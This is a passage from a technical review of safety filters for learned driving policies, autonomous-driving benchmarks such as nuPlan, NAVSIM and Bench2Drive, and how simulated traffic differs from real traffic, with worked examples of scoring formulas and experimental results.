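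At junctions, a filter can use reachable sets, which contain every position another vehicle could occupy at each future moment. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff used a related method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* to verify lane changes and crossings before the car begins them. In the earlier crossing example, where a driver approaching at 50 km/h might accelerate at 2 m/s², such a filter would keep the car waiting until the gap exceeded 60 m.

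Some filters replace the look-ahead calculation with a neural network that estimates whether a state is safe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compared the two approaches on simple simulated car tasks. The filter that simulated the car coming to a stop had no safety violations. The learned filter greatly reduced violations but had no formal guarantee of safety.

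### Filtering a car-following policy

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, tested safety filters on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. They applied the filters to 11 learned controllers and one based on a standard formula, without changing the controllers themselves. In simulated drives of up to 50 seconds, the vehicle ahead either braked at 4 m/s² or drove in stop-and-go traffic. The tested car was sometimes 20 percent heavier than normal, sometimes on a 3-degree slope, and sometimes both, with weaker brakes and a weaker engine as well. A drive counted as safe if the car never collided and always stayed at least 3 m plus the distance it travels in 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead.

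| Filter | Safe drives out of 2,400 | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,001 | 904 |
| Barrier function, one vehicle model | 1,785 | 0 |
| Adaptive error margin | 2,262 | 0 |
| Barrier function, eight vehicle models | 2,375 | 0 |

The best filter accepts an action only if it satisfies the constraint for all eight combinations of two masses, two slopes and two actuator strengths. It changed the controller's action in about 8 percent of steps, and in 0.7 percent it found no acceptable action and braked as hard as it could. The adaptive filter, the main proposal, intervened in 6.6 percent of steps and needed less computing time, but broke the distance rule more often. Filtering also made the ride rougher. In a smaller set of 180 drives, a measure of the sharpest changes in acceleration rose from 0.76 to 2.03 m/s³ with the best filter.

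Some of the controllers were poor to begin with. Without filters, they drove safely in only 8 percent of stop-and-go trials, even with the normal car on a flat road. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a filter can make a bad policy safer, but much less about what it would add to a good one. It also provides little evidence about speeding, because the count of safe drives did not take into account the filters' speed cap of 108 km/h.

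### When predictions are wrong

The adaptive filter adds a margin for prediction errors. Zhou and colleagues measured the errors in 500 single steps and set the margin at a value that about 90 percent of them did not exceed. In a separate test, this margin covered the error in 97 percent of single steps, but each of 120 complete drives had at least one error larger than the margin. At 97 percent coverage, a drive of 500 steps would contain 15 larger errors on average, and one may be enough to break the distance rule.

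Almost all the large errors occurred while the vehicle ahead was braking or accelerating, because the predictor assumed a constant speed. When Zhou and colleagues allowed for accelerations of −4, 0 and 2 m/s², the largest error fell by about 99 percent. But the simulated vehicle used exactly those values, and real drivers also brake at other rates, such as 3 or 7 m/s².

*Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) sets its margin from samples of the front vehicle's acceleration, without assuming how those values are distributed. However, its simulations drew the acceleration independently at every step. A real driver who brakes hard usually keeps braking for a second or more, so large errors tend to occur at consecutive steps.

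An inaccurate model can also cause violations in a system that looks further ahead. Zhou and colleagues tested a planner with a horizon of 20 steps. It found a solution to all 100,000 of its optimisation problems but still broke the distance rule in all 200 drives. They attributed this to a mismatch between the planner's model and the simulated car.

### When no safe action is left

A filter can reach a state in which every available action breaks the constraint. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a table that lists the permitted actions for each combination of safe and unsafe gaps. If the vehicles in front and behind are both too close and the next lane is blocked, the only permitted action is to keep the current speed. This choice is questionable because it stops the car from braking for the vehicle ahead to protect it from the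 one behind. Under RSS, the car behind is responsible for its own gap, so the car in the middle should brake.

Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, designed a filter that cannot run out of actions. Let B be the smallest margin that would occur if every vehicle started braking now and followed its route to a standstill. The filter requires

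B(next state) ≥ (1 − κ) × B(present state)

If B is not negative at the start, full braking is safe and satisfies the condition. B stays non-negative after any permitted action, so full braking is still available at the next step. By induction, the filter always has at least one action to choose from.

Xu and colleagues tested the filter on simulated copies of a roundabout and an unsignalised intersection in Aachen, Germany. They chose ten policies because they drove fast and crashed often. In 60 one-minute runs without a filter, these policies had 1.39 collisions per km, counting contact with the lane edge as a collision. Filters that looked only one step ahead left between 0.25 and 1.22 collisions per km, and each of these collisions followed a step at which the filter had found no acceptable action. The new filter left no collisions and fell back on full braking about 3 times per 1,000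 vehicle steps, compared with 66 for a method that replaces every rejected action with full braking.

The proof assumes that every vehicle runs the filter and broadcasts its position and route without delay, so it doesn't cover pedestrians, cyclists or ordinary drivers. A filter for today's roads would need to make assumptions about their behaviour, as RSS does.

### Measuring a breach

Traffic rules often depend on the order of events. A car that has just suffered a cut-in, for example, has some time to restore its gap. Temporal logic can express such conditions with operators like G, which means "at all times". Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, use a German motorway rule that has roughly this form:

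G(vehicle ahead in the same lane, and no recent cut-in ⇒ gap ≥ safe distance)

A version called signal temporal logic also gives a drive a robustness score for each rule. For a simple distance rule, this is the lowest value during the drive of the gap minus the required distance. If a car must keep 20.8 m and its gap goes from 24 to 21 to 18 m, the robustness is −2.8 m. A positive score shows how much room the car had to spare. One weakness of the measure is that a car 2.8 m too close for a moment gets the same score as one 2.8 m too close for an hour.

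Using this number as a reward encourages compliance but does not guarantee it. Huang and colleagues trained a network to estimate future robustness, so that a planner that looks two seconds ahead could prepare for later violations. In one example, the network's estimates began to fall about 70 m before a no-overtaking sign, compared with 50 m for direct evaluation of the rule, a difference of 0.8 seconds at 25 m/s. They do not report how many violations this prevented.

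A formal rule can also determine which actions a filter permits. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024) did this for ships, and its policy always followed the rules in tests of critical situations. Policies given the rules only through the reward often broke them, even after training. *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) uses reachable sets to check beforehand whether vehicles at road junctions can satisfy a set of rules.

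### Speed limits and ranked rules

A speed limit is the easiest of these rules to enforce. The filter only has to keep the acceleration below (v_limit − v)/Δt, where Δt is the step length. With a step of 0.1 s, a car at 49 km/h in a 50 km/h zone may accelerate at up to 2.8 m/s². Huang and colleagues left the speed limit out of their experiments because a planner can discard any path that exceeds it. In the Aachen simulations, no permitted action could take a vehicle above 50 km/h, so the setup guaranteed perfect compliance.

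The speed limit is harder to apply when it conflicts with another requirement. Suppose a car in a 30 km/h zone must use 40 m of the oncoming lane to pass a parked lorry. It has just moved out when a vehicle comes round a bend 100 m away at 50 km/h. At a steady 30 km/h, the car needs 4.8 seconds to pass. The other vehicle covers 67 m in that time, so the car would need a gap of 107 m. At 40 km/h, 90 m would be enough. If the speed limit is absolute, the car must rely on the oncoming driver to brake.

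Merging can cause a similar conflict. A car that joins a road at the 80 km/h limit, 20 m in front of a lorry doing 90 km/h, will be hit after about 7 seconds unless the lorry slows down. The car could wait for a longer gap, but if its lane ends first, it has to stop and merge from a standstill.

Ranking the rules is one way to handle such conflicts. A planner first selects the paths with the smallest breach of the most important rule, then uses the next rule to choose among those. Huang and colleagues rank safe distance above the no-overtaking sign, and both above a rule against driving faster than traffic on the left. *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2024) builds a ranking into the reward, with larger coefficients for more important rules, and reduces a rule's coefficient when another overrides it. But a weighted sum only approximates a ranking.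 If the reward drops by 10 points for each metre short of the safe distance and by 1 point for each km/h of speeding, a policy will give up half a metre of safe distance to avoid speeding by 6 km/h.

Huang and colleagues say it is reasonable to exceed the speed limit briefly to avoid an obstacle. The UN and EU rules for automated vehicles contain no such exception, so a policy that must obey them can start to pass a lorry only if it can finish at a legal speed while the oncoming lane is still clear.

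### Giving way to the right

In 2022, Zhang, Kacem and colleagues combined a rule monitor with an RSS filter in *Safe and Rule-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving at Intersections*. Their simulated junction had no signs, so German law required drivers to give way to traffic from the right. The policy could drive at 5 m/s, creep at 1 m/s or brake. The monitor recorded an infraction if the car was inside the junction while a vehicle with priority was within 30 m or 3 seconds of it. The filter made the car brake whenever RSS classified the situation as dangerous.

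| Training | Reached goal | Collisions | Right-of-way infractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic reward | 88.6% | 10.9% | 33.3% |
| Penalty for an infraction | 93.3% | 6.7% | 26.5% |
| Reward for waiting | 97.1% | 2.9% | 9.6% |
| Reward for waiting, penalty in dangerous situations | 88.2% | 11.7% | 28.2% |
| Reward for waiting, filter | 96.4% | 0% | 4.5% |
| Reward for waiting, filter and penalty | 98.6% | 0% | 2.6% |

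Each row covers 2,000 test drives. Without the filter, the penalty for dangerous situations made the result worse. The car lost points at every step after crossing the stop line, so the policy learned to drive on quickly instead of waiting. The same penalty improved the result when the filter was there to make the car brake.

The filter prevented every collision in 2,000 drives but not every infraction, probably because RSS lets a car enter ahead of a vehicle that can still stop. The true collision rate could still be as high as 1.5 per 1,000 drives. The other vehicles also always obeyed the priority rule. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the filter replaced the policy's action.

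### Caution and dependence

Filters could make cars drive too cautiously to be useful. In the 2022 experiment, 3.6 percent of drives with the filter alone ran out of time, but adding the penalty reduced this to 1.4 percent. In the Aachen simulations, the filter increased the number of vehicles that reached their exit from 0.87 to 1.20 per second, because crashes no longer removed them from the road. The most cautious setting of κ lowered this rate to 1.02.

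With every vehicle connected, the filtered policies drove more boldly than people. Xu and colleagues compared them with 1,264 drivers recorded at the roundabout. The policies cut the median travel time from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds without a collision, but their motion was about four times as jerky. They had an even chance of entering ahead of a circulating car that was 1.4 seconds away, while human drivers reached even odds at 3.9 seconds. In one case, the circulating car had to slow from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s. The filter prevents collisions but contains no right-of-way rule. For traffic at 8.8 m/s, the EU formula for crossing another vehicle's path would require a gap of about 3 seconds.

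A policy may also come to depend on its filter, because training doesn't discourage dangerous actions if the filter corrects them without penalty. Xu and colleagues therefore trained their policies further with the filter running and penalized each correction. The filter then changed 6.1 percent of actions instead of 13.7 percent. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) changes the filter rather than the policy. The new filter estimates the total of future corrections, so it can make a small correction early, even when the present action is still acceptable.

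The further training also made the policies safer without the filter, reducing collisions from 0.89 to 0.04 per km. That is still one collision every 25 km if the filter fails.

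## Benchmarks that score learned planners on recorded traffic

Scripted traffic follows programmed rules, so a policy can do well by learning the quirks of those rules. Several research groups therefore test policies on scenes recorded on real roads. They usually call the policy a planner, because it outputs a path for the next few seconds, and they publish sets of test scenes, called benchmarks, so that teams can compare results. Most of these benchmarks check carefully for collisions but give much less weight to speed limits, following distance and right of way, and some leave them out.

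### nuPlan's rules

*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a benchmark that the robotaxi developer Motional built from 1,282 hours of manual driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The planner receives a map and a list of nearby objects instead of camera images. A test scene lasts up to 15 seconds, and in closed-loop tests the planner can revise its path ten times a second. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or follow the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula from the junction experiments. Pedestrians and cyclists always repeat their recorded movements.

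The nuPlan (2023) rules penalise only collisions that count as the tested car's fault. The car is at fault if it hits something stationary, if its front hits a moving road user, or if it has a side collision while not fully inside one lane. It is not at fault if it is standing still or another vehicle drives into its rear. These exemptions make sense because a replayed vehicle can't brake for the tested car.

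The exemptions are too broad at junctions. If a planner turns into a main road 10 m ahead of a replayed vehicle doing 50 km/h, that vehicle runs into the back of the car, and the planner loses no points for the collision. The rule for side collisions is also unclear. By nuPlan's wording, a car that stays on one marked path through the junction is not at fault if a crossing vehicle hits its side. *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes the same rule as covering any side collision inside an intersection.

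The time-to-collision check projects every road user forward at its current speed and heading, in steps of 0.1 seconds, for up to 3 seconds. The planner passes if the time to collision stays above 0.95 seconds throughout the scene. The check excludes vehicles behind the car and includes vehicles alongside only during lane changes and at intersections.

This is a lenient standard for a crossing. In the earlier example, a car needs 3.5 seconds to cross a road, and a vehicle 50 m away, approaching at 50 km/h, arrives after 3.6 seconds. The car clears the other vehicle's path about 0.1 seconds before that vehicle arrives, but still passes the check because their projected paths never overlap within 0.95 seconds. The European Union's rule would require the vehicle to be at least 53 m away.

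The same check is nuPlan's only test of following distance. A car that follows 5 m behind another at a steady 50 km/h passes because the gap is not closing, even though UN Regulation 157 requires 20.8 m at that speed. The original proposal, *NuPlan* (2021), listed the time gap to the vehicle ahead among its measures, but the final score does not include it.

Speeding does affect the score. The formula is

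speed score = max(0, 1 − E / (2.23 × T))

where T is the length of the scene in seconds and E is the extra distance, in metres, that the car covers by driving above the limit. A car that drives 2.23 m/s (8 km/h) too fast for the whole scene gets zero, and driving faster still costs nothing more. Inside a junction, nuPlan uses the higher of the limits on the roads the car is leaving and entering.

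The score has no term for right of way, so a planner that pulls out and forces a reactive vehicle to brake hard loses no points as long as it passes the collision checks.

### How the terms combine

nuPlan multiplies some sub-scores and averages others. The result for one scene is

score = (collision × road × direction × movement) × (5 × TTC + 5 × progress + 4 × speed + 2 × comfort) / 16

All the terms lie between 0 and 1. "Road" is zero if the car leaves the drivable area. "Direction" falls to 0.5 and then to zero as the car drives further against oncoming traffic. "Movement" is zero if the car covers less than a fifth of the distance the human driver covered. "TTC" is the time-to-collision check. "Progress" is the distance the car covers as a share of the human's, capped at 1.

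Here are three invented planners in a 15-second scene:

| | Patient | Speeding | Colliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Road, direction, movement | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TTC | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Progress | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Speed | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Comfort | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted average | 0.906 | 0.925 | 0.688 |
| Final score | 0.906 | 0.925 | 0 |

The colliding planner has a respectable average, but the collision term multiplies it by zero. Speeding cannot zero the total, since even a speed score of zero can take away only a quarter of it. The speeding planner scores higher than the patient one, although it drove 8 km/h over the limit for 4.5 seconds to get through a gap that the patient planner let pass.

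Speeding helps a planner's score mainly when a little of it gains a lot of distance, as it can at a junction. It is less worthwhile on an open road. If the human drove at 58 km/h where the limit is 50, a planner that keeps to 50 covers 86 percent of the human's distance and scores 0.957. A planner that copies the human's speed gets the full progress score but a speed score of almost zero, for a total of about 0.75.

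### NAVSIM and its second version

nuPlan's closed-loop tests can't easily handle planners that use cameras, because the recordings don't show what the cameras would have seen from a different position. *NAVSIM* (2024) avoids the problem by giving the planner real camera and lidar data once and asking for a four-second path. The simulator then moves the car along that path while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. *FlowR2A* (2026) calls this closed-loop simulation, but *S2Planner* (2026) points out that the planner never gets another chance to react.

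NAVSIM also excludes easy scenes, which a car could handle well by keeping its speed and heading constant, and scenes in which the human driver scored below 80 out of 100. Before this filtering, the constant-speed car scored 79 and the human drivers scored 91. On the remaining test scenes, the car scored 21 and the humans scored 95.

The first version's formula resembles nuPlan's without the speed limit:

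score = collision × road × (5 × progress + 5 × TTC + 2 × comfort) / 12

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, set the time-to-collision threshold at 0.9 seconds and count side collisions inside an intersection as the car's fault. They wrote terms for speed limits and driving direction but left both out, citing technical issues or little effect on the results. They dropped traffic lights because the labels often wrongly showed human drivers running red lights. nuPlan's software infers a light's colour from how the traffic moves, and it was 68.7 percent accurate in a check of about 1,000 frames.

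NAVSIM's second version multiplies the score by two more terms, for driving direction and traffic lights, and adds lane keeping and another comfort measure to the average. According to *DriveVLA-M0* (2026), the lane-keeping term is switched off at intersections because the map's centre lines may be unreliable there. The score still has no term for speed limits, headway, or stop and yield signs.

A harder set of test scenes adds a second stage. The benchmark first scores the planner's path from the original scene, then gives it artificial camera views from nearby positions and scores its plans from there. The views closest to where the first path ended count most. The benchmark multiplies the scores from the two stages, so a planner that scores 0.9 in the first and averages 0.8 in the second gets 0.72. The second stage tests whether the planner can recover from a small error, although the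 views are made in advance.

The second version also doesn't penalize a planner for failing a check that the human driver failed too. The formula in *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) sets a sub-score to 1 whenever the human's path fails the same check. This removes many false alarms caused by bad labels, but it also means a planner can get dangerously close to the car ahead without penalty if the recorded driver did so. The filter also makes scores harder to compare, since *DriveFuture* (2026) has to separate results from before and after a correction to it.

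### Waymax and Bench2Drive

Waymo's simulator Waymax also starts from recorded scenes, and researchers can let a model control any of the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in them (*Waymax*, 2023). The simulator includes common measures, but users can change or replace every component. A Waymax result therefore means little unless researchers list the measures and state what controlled the traffic.

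Bench2Drive runs in the CARLA simulator instead of on recorded traffic, and researchers often report it next to NAVSIM as a closed-loop check. A planner drives 220 short routes covering 44 kinds of situation. Its Driving Score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each infraction. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives factors of 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that hits another vehicle and then finishes its route scores 60 points, but would score zero on nuPlan. The stricter Success Rate counts only routes that the planner finishes in time without any infraction.

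CARLA's rules also penalise running a stop sign, which makes Bench2Drive the only one of these tests with an explicit rule for junctions without lights. They don't penalise exceeding the speed limit, but they apply a penalty factor of 0.70 each time the car drives too slowly. Bench2Drive's own protocol relaxes the time limit and moves slow driving into a separate Efficiency figure, which *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines as the car's speed relative to nearby traffic at 20 points along the route. The planner Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under CARLA's protocol and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's.

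| | Right of way without lights | Following distance | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | Not scored | Time to collision only | Up to a quarter of the score |
| NAVSIM, first version | Not scored | Time to collision only | Not scored |
| NAVSIM, second version | Not scored | Time to collision, unless the human also failed | Not scored |
| Bench2Drive | Stop signs | Not scored | Not scored |

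### When a simple planner won

Before these benchmarks, researchers mostly ran open-loop tests, which measured how far a planner's path lay from the human driver's. They often used the nuScenes dataset, where about three quarters of the scenes involve driving straight ahead. According to *NAVSIM*, a network that received only the car's own motion, and nothing about the road or other vehicles, matched the best planners on this dataset.

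nuPlan allowed a direct comparison of open-loop and closed-loop results. Karnchanachari and colleagues tested UrbanDriver, a network trained by imitation, and a planner that follows the centre of the lane and sets its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model. The closed-loop figures here come from tests with replayed traffic.

| Scenes | Learned, open-loop | Learned, closed-loop | Rule-based, open-loop | Rule-based, closed-loop |
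|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Following a moving vehicle | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Starting a left turn | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Starting a right turn | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Waiting for a pedestrian | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

The learned planner predicted the human's path well but drove badly when its own errors carried forward, especially in turns. The rule-based planner scored higher with replayed traffic, and its lead was larger with reactive traffic, at 0.76 to 0.67. Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that the reactive test may be unfair because the traffic used the same formula as the rule-based planner, but that can't explain the planner's lead with replayed traffic.

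The pattern held in the 2023 nuPlan competition, where the winning team, from Tübingen, had the lowest open-loop score of the top four but the highest closed-loop scores, about 0.93 with both kinds of traffic. Its planner is mostly rule-based. At each step it generates 15 possible paths by combining three positions in the lane with five target speeds, from 20 to 100 percent of the speed limit. It simulates each path for four seconds, scores the results with a fast copy of nuPlan's own formula and picks the best. If that path would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes hard. A learned component adjusts only the later part of the path, which matters for the open-loop test.

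The planner's target speeds never exceed the speed limit, so its design almost guarantees that it obeys the limit. It also aims for a headway of 1.5 seconds, which the benchmark does not require.

NAVSIM is a one-shot test meant to predict closed-loop results better than distance from the human path does. The NAVSIM paper compares the two measures using 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners on 396 scenes. For every type of planner, the NAVSIM score tracked nuPlan's closed-loop score better than distance from the human path did. Some of this agreement arises because the NAVSIM formula copies much of nuPlan's.

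### Scores since then

Learned planners have since overtaken the 2023 winner's rule-based core on NAVSIM. In *Driving on Registers* (2026), a camera-based network called DrivoR scores 94.6 on the benchmark's first version, against 89.1 for the rule-based planner. The rule-based planner had exact knowledge of its surroundings, but its designers built it to revise its path constantly, which NAVSIM doesn't allow.

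DrivoR's score nearly matches the human drivers' 94.8, but that doesn't mean the network drives as safely. The humans had perfect scores for collisions and staying on the road, partly because the team had removed scenes where the humans did badly. The human drivers lost points almost entirely on progress, which NAVSIM measures against the rule-based planner. DrivoR made more progress but lost points on collisions and staying on the road.

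Closed-loop results in CARLA leave more room for improvement. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of planners that reason about a scene before acting, lists Bench2Drive success rates of up to 57.73 percent. The top score belongs to a model called AutoVLA, which succeeded on 127 of the 220 routes. The survey covers only one family of planners, so others may have scored higher.

*nuPlan-R* (2025) fills nuPlan's scenes with simulated road users that react to the planner, though its results depend on how realistic those road users are. It also reports the share of scenes in which the planner scores above zero, since a good average can hide serious failures.

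### Driving learned without human examples

Unlike most of these planners, the policy in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) trained entirely against copies of itself, without any human data. It drove 1.6 billion km in the simulator Gigaflow, which produced 42 years of driving experience per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors.

The policy beat the previous best results on three independent benchmarks, including tests among recorded human drivers. In a separate long simulation, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues measured an average of 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. Sisask and colleagues cite 3 million km between incidents, which together with the 17.5 years implies an average speed of about 20 km/h.

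This is strong evidence that a policy can learn to avoid collisions without copying people, but much weaker evidence that it can learn right of way. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn that pure self-play can produce effective conventions that are incompatible with people's. The cars in the Tartu experiment avoided each other while often ignoring who had priority, and neither nuPlan nor NAVSIM deducts points for ignoring priority. A high score on those two benchmarks therefore would not rule out the same fault in Gigaflow's policy.

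Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce Gigaflow's result with other software, but their policies did not perform as well. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that Gigaflow trained only on artificial maps, with vehicles that all moved in much the same way.

### Waiting, crawling and going

A planner optimized for the highest score will learn whatever the formula rewards, including some bad driving. In a NAVSIM scene where the human driver pulled out at a junction, a planner that stays put loses all its progress points but keeps the rest, and scores 7/12, or 0.58. A planner that goes scores up to 1 if it crosses safely and 0 if it crashes. If a safe crossing scores the full 1, going has the higher average score unless the probability of a crash is above about 42 percent.

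nuPlan is harsher on waiting. A planner that stays put for the whole scene while the human moved on gets zero, the same as for a crash. But a planner that crawls along and covers a quarter of the human's distance can score 0.77. Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that their measures reward conservative driving.

These incentives matter more now that developers train planners on the metrics themselves. The winner of the first NAVSIM competition, in 2024, learned to predict the benchmark's sub-scores for many candidate paths and then chose among them. *FlowR2A* builds its training reward from the benchmark's score. Training on the metrics is a sensible way to teach a planner to avoid collisions, but the first NAVSIM formula gives it no incentive to keep to the speed limit.

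### Small samples and imperfect recordings

The test sets are short. NAVSIM's 12,000 test samples add up to about 13 hours, or 400 km at an average of 30 km/h. American drivers have a police-recorded crash about once every 800,000 km, so a planner could pass every scene and still crash hundreds of times as often as they do. The samples are harder than ordinary driving, which makes each one more informative, but many come from the same stretches of road. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) counts only 136 separate test scenes. nuPlan's recordings, which NAVSIM also uses, include no night driving or heavy rain.

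Errors in the recordings also limit what the scores can show. Dauner and colleagues replayed the human drivers' own movements in 1,118 nuPlan scenes, and the humans scored only 99 percent on avoiding at-fault collisions, which would mean a crash about every 25 minutes. Most of these collisions probably come from errors in the recorded position or size of other vehicles. The 2023 winners' planner had at-fault collisions in about 2 percent of scenes, some of them because vehicles appeared suddenly in front of it when they came into the recording car's view. The benchmark is therefore too noisy to separate a good planner from a very good one, though it can identify a poor one.

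The same replay shows that human driving is an imperfect reference. Motional had told its drivers to drive safely, yet they failed the time-to-collision check in about 6 percent of scenes and scored 97 percent on speed limits. Dauner and colleagues write that the drivers frequently exceeded the limit. Their own planner scored 100 percent on speed limits but only 90 to 92 percent on progress, partly because it obeyed the limit and fell behind human drivers who were speeding.

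## How simulated traffic differs from real traffic

Many benchmark scenes come from real roads, but the tests run on computers, so the results apply to real driving only if the simulated cameras, brakes and drivers behave enough like real ones. The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and on the road. A simulator that is too easy hides real failures, and other flaws in a simulator can produce failures that would never happen on the road.

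### Which part of the gap matters for which task

A simulator can misrepresent the sensor images, the vehicle's response to commands, the road with its signs and map, or the behaviour of other road users.

At intersections without traffic lights, the behaviour of other road users matters most. Suppose a car pulls out 40 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h and takes 3.5 seconds to cross. If the approaching driver starts to brake after half a second, gentle braking of 1.9 m/s² avoids a crash. If the driver takes 2 seconds to react, avoiding a crash requires emergency braking of 7.7 m/s². A policy trained among simulated drivers with half-second reactions could learn that a 40 m gap is comfortable.

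For following distance, the main concern is how accurately the simulator models brake delay and deceleration. Suppose it leaves out 0.2 seconds of brake delay and assumes deceleration of 7 m/s² for a car that can brake at only 6 m/s². At 50 km/h, the simulated stopping distance would be 5.1 m too short, about a quarter of the gap that UN Regulation 157 requires at that speed. Engineers can measure both quantities on a test track, so this error is comparatively easy to fix.

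Errors in signs and maps matter most for speed limits. A simulator usually checks for speeding against the same limit it gives the policy, so a policy that always obeys the limit in its map would never speed in such a simulator. On the road, a lorry may hide the sign, or a road crew may have put up a temporary limit that the map lacks. If the map showed too high a limit on 2 percent of the real route, the same policy could speed for 2 km in every 100.

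Research on how simulation differs from real driving has concentrated on sensing. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) classified 235 studies of these differences. Of these, 84 dealt only with sensing, 51 only with the driving scene and 21 only with the vehicle's response. Fifteen dealt only with the behaviour of other road users, and another 21 combined that behaviour with something else. Only 34 studies reported safety outcomes such as collisions. Many of the others compared images, detections or paths, but a policy can drive differently on a simulated street than on a real one even when the simulation looks convincing.

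### Scoring simulated road users

The best-known public test of simulated traffic is Waymo's Sim Agents challenge. Entrants receive one second of recorded traffic and a map, and must simulate the next 8 seconds 32 times for every vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist. As Waymo's *Sim Agents* explains, each recording contains only one real future, so the score measures how likely that future is, judging by the 32 simulated ones. If a real car was travelling at 10 m/s at some moment, and it travels at about that speed in 8 of the 32 simulations, the model gets a likelihood of roughly 0.25 for that car's speed at that moment. Waymo makes similar comparisons for acceleration, turning, distance to the nearest road user, time to collision, collisions, position on the road and red-light running, and combines them into one realism score.

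Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, list results from the 2025 leaderboard:

| Simulated traffic | Motion | Interaction | Use of the road | Overall realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps a constant velocity | 0.225 | 0.433 | 0.454 | 0.399 |
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.430 | 0.711 | 0.836 | 0.699 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.494 | 0.811 | 0.919 | 0.786 |
| The recorded future itself | 0.557 | 0.858 | 0.959 | 0.833 |

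The recorded future scores only 0.833, so that is the practical ceiling. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes SMART-R1, which has the highest score on the list. Its score is 89 percent of the way from the constant-velocity score to that of the recorded future. Waymo held no formal challenge in 2026, but it invites researchers on its *Challenges* page to keep submitting results.

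Many reinforcement learning experiments use traffic that is less realistic by this measure. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, the simulator used in several of the junction studies, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version of the test. Cornelisse and colleagues measured 0.68 for road users trained purely by self-play and 0.725 for those also trained on a little human data. A model trained by imitation scored 0.755 but collided more often than the self-play models.

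A high realism score therefore doesn't guarantee sensible driving. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, counted collisions among all moving road users in nine-second scenes. In the recordings, 0.56 percent of road users appeared to collide, presumably because of errors in their recorded size or position. With CAT-K, a leading imitation model, 3.41 percent collided. The share of scenes with a traffic violation was 20.7 percent in the recordings and 36.5 percent with CAT-K. If the recorded collisions are all measurement errors, each simulated road user collides about once every five minutes. Such traffic can expose a policy to varied situations, but it can't be used to predict how often the policy would crash on real roads.

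Wang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to gaps in what the recording car's sensors captured. If a driver brakes for an obstacle outside the sensors' view, the recording shows a car stopping for no apparent reason. A model that imitates the recording learns to stop without cause, which is a particular problem when testing following distance.

The realism score also has no separate measure for speeding or for giving way at junctions without lights. It does include distance and time to collision, so it is more informative about following distance.

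### The same manoeuvre in simulation and on a track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compared simulated tests with tests of a full-size car on a track in California. The car ran Apollo, an open-source driving system that detects objects with neural networks. It turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian dummy began to cross the road, paused and then continued. A test counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other.

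The researchers simulated 1,294 variants, about 2 percent of which were unsafe. They then drove seven of these variants on the track, for 23 runs in total. The two that had been unsafe in simulation were also unsafe in five of eight track runs, one of which ended in a collision. The five that had been safe in simulation produced one unsafe run in 15. The simulator was useful for finding dangerous situations, but one unsafe run in 15 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.2 to 32 percent for these five variants.

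In 17 of the 23 track runs, the car stayed further from the pedestrian than in the matching simulation, so on average the simulator did not overstate the car's safety. But individual results varied widely. One variant had a minimum distance of 4.8 m in simulation and between 3.4 and 14.4 m on the track. Another had a minimum of 5.9 m in simulation, but in one track run the car came within 1.9 m of the pedestrian, a near miss. Some of this variation arose because a person had to start the pedestrian dummy by hand when a timer ran out.

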